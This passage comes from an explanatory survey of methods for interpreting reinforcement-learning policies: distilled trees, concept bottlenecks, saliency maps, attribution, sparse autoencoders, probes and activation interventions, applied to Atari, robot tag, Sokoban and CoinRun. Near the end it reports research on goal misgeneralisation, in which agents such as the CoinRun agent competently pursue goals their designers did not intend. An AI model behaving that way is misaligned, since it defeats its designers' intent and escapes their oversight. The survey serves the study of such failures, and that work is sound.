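Kohler and colleagues distilled existing networks into about 40,000 students and measured how readable each was. The students were trees with 4 to 128 nodes, "oblique" trees whose tests can combine several inputs, single-layer formulas like the one for *MountainCar*, and small neural networks. The tasks included simple control exercises, simulated robots, and four Atari games.

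Testing 40,000 policies on people would be impractical, so the researchers used two substitutes for Lipton's simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands in for the effort of following one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out, because ready-made software hides the differences between policies. Without this step, a large tree and a small one seemed almost equally readable.

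The two measures, time and size, can disagree. Trees do well on time. A balanced tree with 256 leaves, for example, needs only eight questions to reach an action. But when measured by size, a small neural network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

Making policies readable lowered scores slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. Students almost always matched their teachers on the simple control exercises. On the simulated robots and the Atari games, the average student closed well under half the gap between random play and the teacher's score, although that average includes very small students and the best did much better. In *Pong*, trees gave the best combination of score and readability, and no policy below a certain level of readability solved the game. This may be because a simple student can't copy its teacher's quirks. In *LunarLander*, where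 the agent lands a spacecraft, a small neural network gave the best combination. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, no student reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving it.

Much of the difference in readability between tasks seems to come from the number of inputs. *Pong* has 20 inputs in this study and *Seaquest* has 180. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how readable a task's best policies would be. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance when they measured readability by time, and 36% when they measured it by size.

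For the Atari games, the researchers used software that gives the trees the positions of objects such as the ball and the paddles instead of pixels. A tree can test where the ball is because the software has already located it, just as Cuccu's six neurons depend on a dictionary of pictures. Trees that had to test the brightness of single pixels would be far harder to understand.

Neither a policy's size nor its running time would reveal that problem. If somebody replaced "height of the ball" with an obscure mixture of 20 measurements and called it x7, the policy would have the same number of bytes and take the same time to run, but nobody could say what it was doing. Size and running time only show whether a person could work through a policy, and the earlier example of the 17 torques showed that a person can do that and still not understand it.

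### Making a network use named concepts

Someone has to supply a tree or a formula with meaningful inputs. A network with a concept bottleneck learns to produce them from the observation. Its first part predicts a short list of human-chosen concepts, and its second part uses those predictions to choose an action. Training penalizes the network for wrong concept predictions as well as for poor play. If no other information reaches the second part, the action can depend only on the predicted concepts.

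Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers follow fixed strategies to reach a goal, and the defenders learn to stop them. The concepts were whether an opponent is close enough to tag, which opponent to chase, whether the attackers are coming from the left, from the right or at random, and the direction and distance of each opponent. With two robots on each side, these concepts take up 13 numbers. In a "hard" version of the network, only these numbers reach the second part. A "soft" version passes on the first three concepts, which take up nine numbers, plus 23 numbers that the network can use for anything else.

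The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then put them on real robots. They also measured what happened when an outside source replaced every wrong concept with the right one. The defenders won this share of the two-against-two games:

| Policy | Simulation | Real robots | Real robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: concepts only | 83% | 25% | 95% |
| Soft: some concepts, plus free numbers | 51% | 10% | 0% |
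| No concepts | 19% | 35% | not possible |

In simulation, the hard version performed best of the three, so here too readability didn't reduce performance. But the researchers had helped it by picking concepts that were useful for the game and giving it their correct values during training. The network without concepts had no such help, and it learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag. This strategy worked about as well on real robots as in simulation, because it didn't depend on what the opponents were doing.

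The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the hard policy's estimates of its concepts were badly wrong, especially for the directions of the opponents. Once these were corrected, the same second part of the policy won 95% of its games instead of 25%. Each policy played only 20 real games, but that difference is too large to be down to luck. An engineer could conclude that the fault lay in how the policy estimated the situation and leave the rest alone.

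An algorithm that knew the true values made these corrections at every time step, which no one could do by hand. It also helped that the algorithm corrected every mistake. When it corrected only the directions and distances, the hard policy won 80% of its real games. When it also corrected the range and the choice of opponent, but not the attackers' strategy, the policy won 60%. A person who fixed the one error they had noticed could therefore make the policy worse.

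Zabounidis and colleagues also set concepts to chosen values, whether or not those values were correct. The defenders tried to tag far more often when "opponent in range" was switched on, and moved to intercept on the left when "attackers coming from the left" was switched on. These interventions show that the policy uses the concepts, which a probe could not establish. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* applies the same method to teamwork and reports that changing the concepts reliably detects whether agents have learned to coordinate. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which splits Atari policies into a series of bottlenecks, reports that inspecting them helped reveal agents pursuing unintended goals.

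Even with a hard bottleneck, the second part of the network is still a neural network, and knowing that it uses the distance to an opponent doesn't explain how it uses it. The list also has to include the concepts the policy needs. When the researchers trained a hard policy without the directions and distances, its win rate in simulation fell from 83% to 23%. People can guess what a player needs to know in tag, but nobody has managed to write down how to judge a position in Go. A bottleneck of concepts from instructional books would probably make a Go network play worse, and it would rule out any concept that people don't already have.

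Labelling concepts by hand also takes a long time. The tag policies trained for 10 million time steps, and a person who labelled one step per second would need 116 days without sleep. The tag researchers could calculate the correct values from the simulator, but that isn't possible for a concept like "pedestrian about to cross". *LICORICE*, a training method published in 2025, needs labels for only a small set of situations.

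### Explaining the copy or the original

The main objection to distillation is that a readable tree can choose the same actions as a network but choose them in a different way, so understanding the tree doesn't necessarily explain the network. In the training levels of *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end, so a tree that went to the coin and a tree that went to the end of the level would both have reproduced the agent's behaviour perfectly. Letting the student tree play and recording more situations from those levels wouldn't have shown which was right.

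A smaller network or readable program trained to imitate a large network rarely matches it perfectly. A decision tree that agrees with the network on 99% of decisions still disagrees with it about ten times in a game of 1,000 moves. Those disagreements may well occur in the unusual situations that made someone want an explanation.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) combines distillation with concepts. How far this answers the objection depends on where the concepts come from. If a researcher takes them from the network's own activations, the student works with information that the network contains. The student could still combine the concepts differently from the network, or rely on one that the network carries but does not use. Somebody would also have to decide what each extracted concept stands for, which is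 easy to get wrong.

A better answer is to have the tree control the robot instead of the network. An explanation of the tree is then an explanation of what the robot does, and it no longer matters why the network behaved as it did. The tree may have inherited the network's mistakes, but an engineer can find them by reading the tree and then change the faulty branch. A computer can also check a small policy more thoroughly than a large one. For example, it can search for any situation in which the policy would push a spacecraft downwards when the craft is close to the ground. If there are none, the policy cannot make that mistake. Kohler and colleagues ran similar checks on their formulas and small neural networks, and found that the time needed rose steeply as the policies became less readable.

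Replacing the network with a readable copy seems to me the right choice wherever the copy performs well enough, and for *MountainCar* or *Pong* there is little reason to keep the network. If the copy performs well, it also doesn't matter much whether it is faithful to the original. But this doesn't help with *Seaquest*, where none of the copies was good enough, or with a car that has only a camera, where a decision tree would first need another network to find the road. Someone who keeps the original network because it performs better can't confidently rely on the copy to explain it, and has to look for concepts in the network itself.

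## How do researchers look for concepts, and how can each method mislead?

Methods for finding concepts inside a network range from sorting its activations to changing them. Changing them generally gives stronger evidence, but researchers first need an idea of what to change, so most investigations start by examining the activations.

### Sorting situations by their activations

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) looked for structure in networks that play the Atari games *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Pacman*. They let each network play and recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. To visualise these activations, they used t-SNE, which draws each state as a dot on a flat map and keeps states with similar activations close together as far as possible. They then coloured the dots by facts such as the position of the ball, and worked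 out by hand what the states in each cluster had in common.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball can destroy bricks from above the wall. The map had three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and once the agent entered them, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from a bug that sometimes let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel, and the network gave the states in this cluster the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the activations depend on how the game works as well as on the pixels.

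A map like this can mislead because researchers choose what the colours represent. If a cluster depends on a property they did not colour, it will seem to have no meaning. Clusters can also appear when the network has learned nothing, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and even an untrained network would give them similar activations. Making the same map for an untrained network would show how much of the structure comes from the screens alone.

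The map also can't show how the network uses a distinction. In *Seaquest*, a submarine has to rescue divers, and it loses a life if it surfaces without one. Zahavy and colleagues found separate clusters for states in which the submarine had a diver on board. Having a diver didn't raise the network's estimate of future reward, but it did affect when the submarine surfaced. The researchers learned this from the value estimates and the agent's behaviour, since the clusters would have looked the same whatever effect the diver had.

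### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. The results are often hard to read, partly because such changes needn't correspond to anything that could happen in a game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small regions instead. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

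I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so only that spot in the frame is blurred. The network then scores each action on both the original frame and the altered one. The saliency of the spot is half the sum of the squared differences between each action's two scores. For example, if the scores for "left" and "right" change from 2 and 0 to 1.5 and 1, the saliency is ½ × (0.5² + 1²) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame, which takes 256 blurs, and made a separate map for the value estimate.

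They used the maps to revise their ideas about several agents. Their *Pong* agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the map showed that as the ball approached, the agent's own paddle mattered and hardly anything else did, including the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent.

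That may be right, but the map doesn't establish it. The agent had a memory, and the researchers blurred only the latest frame. The earlier frames had already shown where the ball was going, so blurring the ball once might make little difference even if the agent relied on it completely. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and describe their experiments on it as preliminary.

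They also ran a test with a known answer. They trained some agents to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's next move. Other agents got random pixels there and had to use the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. They showed videos to about 30 engineering students and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the agent that used the game itself rose from 35% without saliency maps to 58% with them. The maps helped to expose the agent that relied on the added pixels, but about four in ten students still chose wrongly.

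### Testing the stories that maps suggest

A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter to an agent's decision but not why, and people tend to fill in the reason themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that a *Seaquest* agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

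Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game. They used a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can move objects and the game draws the new screen itself, which avoids the odd-looking images that blurring produces.

The gap in the bricks was bright on the saliency map, so the first explanation was that the *Breakout* agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the gap should have stayed bright when researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it became fainter when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The brightness therefore depended on where the gap was, which doesn't fit a general concept of "tunnel".

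The second test used *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, in which the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, so the score did matter, as the maps suggested. But some changes did much more harm than others, while the maps looked nearly the same in every case, so the maps alone couldn't show which changes would hurt the agent.

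For the third, they noticed that enemies in *Amidar* seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies. They measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and found no substantial correlation. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency, so the pattern was only an impression.

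These tests covered two games and one kind of agent, so they don't show that most published claims are wrong. Greydanus and colleagues' *Breakout* agent, for example, had a memory and could have worked differently. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating a saliency map as a source of ideas and writing each idea as a claim that an experiment could refute.

### Do the maps help people predict an agent?

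Even a saliency map that doesn't explain a policy could be useful if it helped people predict what the policy will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at 14 points, predicted which of four areas it would attack. After each prediction, one group saw saliency maps, and another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

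At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Saliency maps on their own had a marginal benefit, and the difference between people who had seen them and people who hadn't could have been chance (p = 0.086).

Predictions varied mostly with the situation, and no group improved during the session. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, all four groups did no better than guessing. At three of the 14 points, the people with the most information did worst and those with none did best. Some of the people with the most information tried to use everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to work.

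*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly reports that people predicted a *Pac-Man* agent's moves equally well from ordinary screenshots and from maps that highlighted whole objects. This result and the experiment on engineering students suggest that saliency maps are better for noticing that an agent depends on something it shouldn't than for predicting its next move.

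### Splitting a layer into parts

A saliency map highlights parts of the screen, not features inside the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for such features in a network that plays *CoinRun*. They examined a hidden layer with 32 channels to find which patterns across those channels mattered for the value estimate.

Their first step was attribution, which divides the value estimate among the activations. A simple version multiplies each activation by the slope of the value estimate, meaning how fast the estimate rises as that activation rises. This can go wrong. Suppose the estimate rises in step with an activation until both reach 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the slope at that point is zero, and the activation gets no credit even though the whole estimate came from it. Hilton and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients,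 which takes the average slope as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. In the example the average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. In symbols, if F is the value estimate as a function of the activations a, the contribution of activation aᵢ is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(ta) dt

The contributions always add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero.

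Hilton and colleagues calculated these contributions for a few thousand screens and put them in a table, with one column for each channel and one row for each position on each screen. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table X as the product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

Each row of H is a pattern across the 32 channels, and W records how strongly each pattern is present at each position. No number in W or H may be negative, so the patterns can't cancel each other, which tends to make them easier to read. Contributions can be negative, so the researchers stored the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Finally, they looked at the pieces of screen where each pattern was strongest and named the pattern, for example "coin" or "enemy moving left".

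Another method generates an image from scratch to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It works well for networks trained on photographs, but in this network it produced only clouds of colour for layers beyond the first.

Naming the patterns is the weakest step. A name based on the strongest examples of a pattern may leave out much of what the pattern responds to. The coin pattern also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that showed the agent was running right at full speed. People can also disagree about whether a pattern is interpretable. When two researchers independently judged the patterns in a network trained on few levels, one found 52.5% of them interpretable and the other 8.75%. For a network trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25% and 70%.

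Attribution can also mislead. A buzzsaw that kills the player sometimes made a positive contribution to the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues think this happens because some objects tend to appear together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the right total, but the second makes the wall seem harmful. In unusual situations, a large part of the attribution also lay outside the patterns the researchers had extracted.

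### Sparse autoencoders

Matrix factorisation of this kind summarises a layer with fewer patterns than it has channels. If a network uses superposition, a layer holds more features than that, and the researcher needs a longer list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns one. It receives a layer's activations h and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

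f = ReLU(Eh + c)
ĥ = Df + d

Each number in f is the strength of one dictionary entry, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to it. E, D, c and d are set by training, and ĥ is the reconstruction of the original activations. In the basic version, training minimizes this loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries in use, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

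In the invented game with a coin, an enemy and a ladder, the two units had activations of 0.5 and 0.87 when the coin and the enemy were both in view. Suppose λ is 0.1. If the autoencoder correctly used its "coin" and "enemy" entries at strength 1 each, the loss would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single entry pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87) could reconstruct the same activations at strength 1, for a loss of only 0.1. If coins and enemies often appear together, training may therefore create an entry for "coin and enemy", although the network stores them separately.

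The penalty also makes the readings slightly too low. Reading a lone coin at strength 1 gives a loss of 0.1, but reading it at 0.95 gives a loss of only 0.0975, because the reconstruction error adds less to the loss than the lower strength removes.

The loss has no term for whether an entry makes sense to a person or affects what the policy does. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may have separate entries for "coin on the left" and "coin on the right" where a smaller one has just "coin", and neither is obviously wrong. A useful check is to replace the layer's activations with their reconstruction and let the policy play. If it plays much worse, the dictionary has missed something the policy needs, even if the average error is tiny.

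### Probes

A researcher using a probe starts with a concept and tests whether the network's activations contain it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses probes on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. One of the concepts is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. It has five possible values, or classes: up, down, left, right and never.

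The network has 32 channels at each square of the board. A linear probe takes these 32 activations, g, and computes a score for each class k:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The dot means multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding up the products. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. For example, if there are two channels, g is (1, 2), the weights for "up" are (0, 2), and the weights for "left" are (1, 0), then the score for "up" is 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 and the score for "left" is 1, so the probe predicts "up". With 32 channels and five classes, a probe has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. Training the probe adjusts these parameters and leaves the policy unchanged.

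A high score can mislead in several ways, for example when some classes are much more common than others. If the agent never pushes a box off 90% of the squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which rates a probe on each class separately and averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The probe that always predicts "never" would score about 0.19 out of 1.

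The concept may also be easy to read from the input. A probe for "wall here" would succeed in almost any network, because the screen shows the walls and the first layers pass that information on. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the observation. If that probe does nearly as well as one trained on the activations, the network may have added nothing. An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline, because even random layers mix information from neighbouring squares in ways that can help a probe.

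Finally, a probe may learn to compute a concept that the network itself doesn't represent. To test for this, researchers can use a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. For example, they might assign a random direction to each arrangement of walls and boxes around a square, use the same direction whenever that arrangement appears, and train a probe to predict it. Nothing in the policy's training depends on these directions, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. If a probe scores 85% on the real concept and 80% on the random labels, its success is little evidence that the network represents the concept. A probe with 160 parameters has little capacity to memorise thousands of boards, but one with thousands of inputs, or with hidden layers, has far more.

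None of these checks shows whether the policy uses the information. Suppose a layer has two units, one that tracks enemies and another that tracks ladders, and the next layer gives the ladder unit a weight of zero. A probe could detect ladders perfectly from this layer, yet ladders would have no effect on the policy through it. A later section covers real cases from the same Sokoban design, where a probe can predict a concept fairly well but the agent's moves barely change when researchers alter that concept.

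A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose a network has one unit for each of two doors, and each unit is on when its door is open. No linear probe can read "exactly one door is open" from those two units, because the answer is yes when only one unit is on and no when both or neither are. The network's next layer could still compute it easily.

### Changing the activations

Interventions can show whether a policy uses a concept. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used this formula to raise a probe's score for a chosen class to at least α:

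h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the original list of activations, p is the list of weights the probe uses for that class, and h′ is the new list of activations. Take the two-channel example again, with h = (1, 2), p = (0, 2) and α = 10:

1. The present score is h · p = 4, which is 6 short of the target.
2. ‖p‖², the sum of the squared weights, is 0² + 2² = 4, so p/‖p‖² = (0, 0.5).
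3. The change is 6 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 3), and h′ = (1, 5).

The new score is 1 × 0 + 5 × 2 = 10, as intended. The first activation stays the same because the probe doesn't use it. If the score had already been above 10, the formula would have changed nothing. It always makes the smallest change that reaches the target.

Bush and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the probe's weights to the activations. In the example, this gives (1, 4) and a score of 8. The method raises the score by the same amount in every situation, which may be too little in some and more than necessary in others. Researchers can also remove a feature. Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that one direction had no effect on it, which is equivalent to changing (1, 2) to (1, 0).

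Seeing the agent's behaviour change as predicted is much better evidence than a probe's score. But any large enough intervention on a network may change its behaviour, so researchers need a comparison. Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions with random directions of about the same length. In one set of levels, the random directions sent the agent along the intended route about 30% of the time, so a 30% success rate for the real direction would not have shown that it had any special effect.

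A harder problem is that the new activations may be unlike any the network has produced before. If the second unit never goes above 3 in normal play, then training has not prepared the later layers for (1, 5), and their response may be poor evidence of how they normally work. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high α could make the agent move at random, while a low one might have no effect. They also suspect that some interventions failed because they changed the activations at one square while the neighbouring squares still carried information about the old plan.

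One remedy is to copy activations from a real situation. A researcher runs the network on a screen with an enemy and on one without, copies the supposed enemy feature from the first run into the second, and checks whether the agent dodges. The network really produces each copied value, although the combination with the other activations may still be new. Changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but changing only one thing in a game is difficult. For example, moving the player to test a concept of location also changes the distance to every enemy.

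A policy may use a concept even if an intervention on that concept has no effect. The network may have a second way to detect the same thing, in the same layer or in another, that still works when the first is disabled.

### Several explanations for one network

An explanation that passes an intervention test may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which takes two yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if exactly one of them is yes.

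A program can compute the XOR of A and B in more than one way. It could work out "at least one of them" and "both of them", and answer yes if the first holds and the second doesn't. It could also work out "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either holds. Both methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps, so they are incompatible accounts of what the hidden units stand for.

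Méloux and colleagues tried two common research strategies. The first is to find a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. They found many different parts that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations of the same part. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for its steps in the network by copying activations from one run to another. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

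XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of a network that computes it has few chances to fail. A policy deals with an enormous number of situations, and each could rule out an explanation. But a large network also has vastly more parts where researchers could find a match, and they can't search them all. It's unclear which difference matters more, and experiments on tiny networks can't settle it.

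Méloux and colleagues point out that a single explanation may not always be necessary. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any account that makes the right predictions. This seems fair for an engineer who needs to know whether a robot will stop when its foot slips, but less so for someone who claims to know what the network is computing. That person should at least look for a rival explanation and an experiment for which the two predict different results.

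### What a claimed concept should pass

Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a network represents a plan only if a simple model can predict the plan from the activations and changing the activations changes the plan accordingly. The failures of the other methods suggest two more requirements. Suppose someone claims that the humanoid's controller contains the concept "the left foot will land next".

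A probe should identify the concept in runs it wasn't trained on, and should do clearly better than a probe on the raw input or one trained on random labels. For example, the controller's 376 inputs already include external forces on the body, so a probe might easily read "the left foot is on the ground" from the input alone.

To test whether the feature has a causal effect, researchers change it and check whether the gait changes in a way they predicted in writing, such as the left leg preparing to take the robot's weight. A random change of the same size shouldn't do this. If the robot just falls over, the experiment has shown only that the controller is easy to destabilize.

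**Agreement across situations.** The feature should keep its meaning when the robot walks slowly, stumbles or is pushed from the side. Otherwise it may be tracking something that only correlates with the left foot in ordinary walking, as the end of the level coincided with the coin in *CoinRun*.

**Agreement across training runs.** Researchers should train several controllers from different random starting weights and look for the concept in each. The order of units is arbitrary, so the feature may be in a different place in each controller. Researchers have to find it again and compare what it responds to and what it does. Bush and colleagues trained probes from five random starts on one network, which tests whether the probe is reliable but not whether other networks learn the concept. If only one controller in ten has the concept, the claim about that controller may still be true, but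 the next controller probably won't have it.

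## Do policies that play video games contain concepts a person would recognise?

*CoinRun* is a good place to look for concepts, because a player can describe almost everything that matters in it. The agent runs and jumps from left to right, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program builds each level at random from these pieces. Hilton and colleagues trained a network on the game for about two billion time steps, then tried to work out what it had learned.

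The network takes one image of 64 × 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. Two small squares in the corner of the image show how fast the agent is moving, since a single image wouldn't otherwise show this. Five convolutional layers process the image, and further layers turn the result into a value estimate and a score for each of nine actions. The agent earns a reward only for getting the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level.

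### Coins and buzzsaws in the third layer

Hilton and colleagues used attribution and matrix factorisation to find patterns across each layer's channels that mattered for the value estimate. In the third convolutional layer, they found patterns for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, long walls, and the edges of boxes and platforms. Most of these patterns were close to single channels, so the layer had roughly one channel for coins and another for buzzsaws. Some labels were less clear. One pattern responded to "agent or enemy moving right", another to buzzsaws or platforms, and the researchers put a question mark after a third label.

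They could interpret little in the other layers. The early layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements, and the late ones responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. A person can therefore recognise much of what this network detects but can't follow how those detections lead it to jump.

The network's design also helped. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers instead of the 12 in the design they started from, and this seemed to matter more than any of their other changes. With 12 layers, the object patterns were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable ones.

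The patterns helped to explain mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200, and in one failure an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, so it drifted too far right and hit it. In another level, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. The estimate once fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the agent, crouching and coloured grey-blue, for a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues hand-picked the failures they describe, but errors like these support the labels, since a coin detector should respond to things that look like coins.

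### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights to stop the buzzsaw pattern from reaching the next layer. In a separate copy, they did the same for the pattern for left-moving enemies. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted the agent's deaths by cause. They also ran the original network on levels where the buzzsaws were invisible.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
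|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on deaths from other dangers. Removing the pattern for left-moving enemies raised deaths from both left-moving and right-moving enemies, but some overlap was likely because enemies can turn round. These results are good evidence that the network uses the concepts of a buzzsaw and a left-moving enemy.

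An agent that couldn't detect buzzsaws should do about as badly as one facing invisible buzzsaws. The agent failed 0.37% of the time before the edit and 32.20% of the time when buzzsaws were invisible, and the edit raised its failure rate only 39% of the way between the two. By repeating the procedure, Hilton and colleagues got about 50% of the way, but they couldn't go further without harming the agent's other abilities. "Buzzsaw detector" is a fair name for the pattern, but disabling it doesn't fully blind the agent to buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the researchers hadn't found.

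### The diversity hypothesis

The readable patterns were all about objects, and the arrangement of objects varies between *CoinRun* levels. The game has only a handful of drawings and a few fixed rules. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to arise at a given level of description if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. A network trained on the same few game levels can memorise them without learning a general coin detector, but such a detector becomes useful when the levels keep changing and memorising no longer works.

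They tested this by training networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. The table gives the average of the four ratings, along with the share of unfamiliar levels the networks completed:

| Training levels | Unfamiliar levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
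| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so training scores could not show which kind of network it was. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how much time was left. Its features also picked out irrelevant background objects.

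Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the networks got better at unfamiliar levels but didn't become more readable. They did become more readable between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, when their performance on unfamiliar levels hardly improved. Either readability depends on more than how well a network plays unfamiliar levels, or the ratings are too noisy to tell.

The two researchers disagreed widely about some networks, so the ratings are noisy. Nobody told them how many levels each network had trained on, but they could have guessed the number from how smooth the value estimate was. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

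One of their own experiments suggests it needs refining. They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated drawings, but this didn't make generated images of its features readable, as they had hoped. They suspect the agent could still rely on simple visual shortcuts. If so, the variety has to be of a kind that the network must deal with to do the task.

The evidence is firmer that a lack of variety leads to memorising. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that always played a game's levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The experiment didn't measure whether people could interpret the agents' features.

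Later studies of similar games have tested the hypothesis only indirectly, because they used networks trained on 100,000 levels or more and didn't repeat the comparison with fewer. They can show whether variety leads to readable features, but not whether such features can form without it.

### When an agent learns the wrong goal

Knowing which objects a network detects isn't enough to predict what the agent will pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The *CoinRun* agent did this when it ran past a moved coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained other agents that headed for the corner of a maze where the cheese used to be, or that collected keys for their own sake and not just to open chests. Tests on the training levels can't reveal the problem, so some researchers look for goals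 inside the network.

For the coin pattern in Hilton and colleagues' network, attribution showed only that a coin raised the value estimate. The agent might still ignore the coin and just run to the right. Hilton and colleagues removed buzzsaws and left-moving enemies from the network's view, but they report no such edit for coins.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

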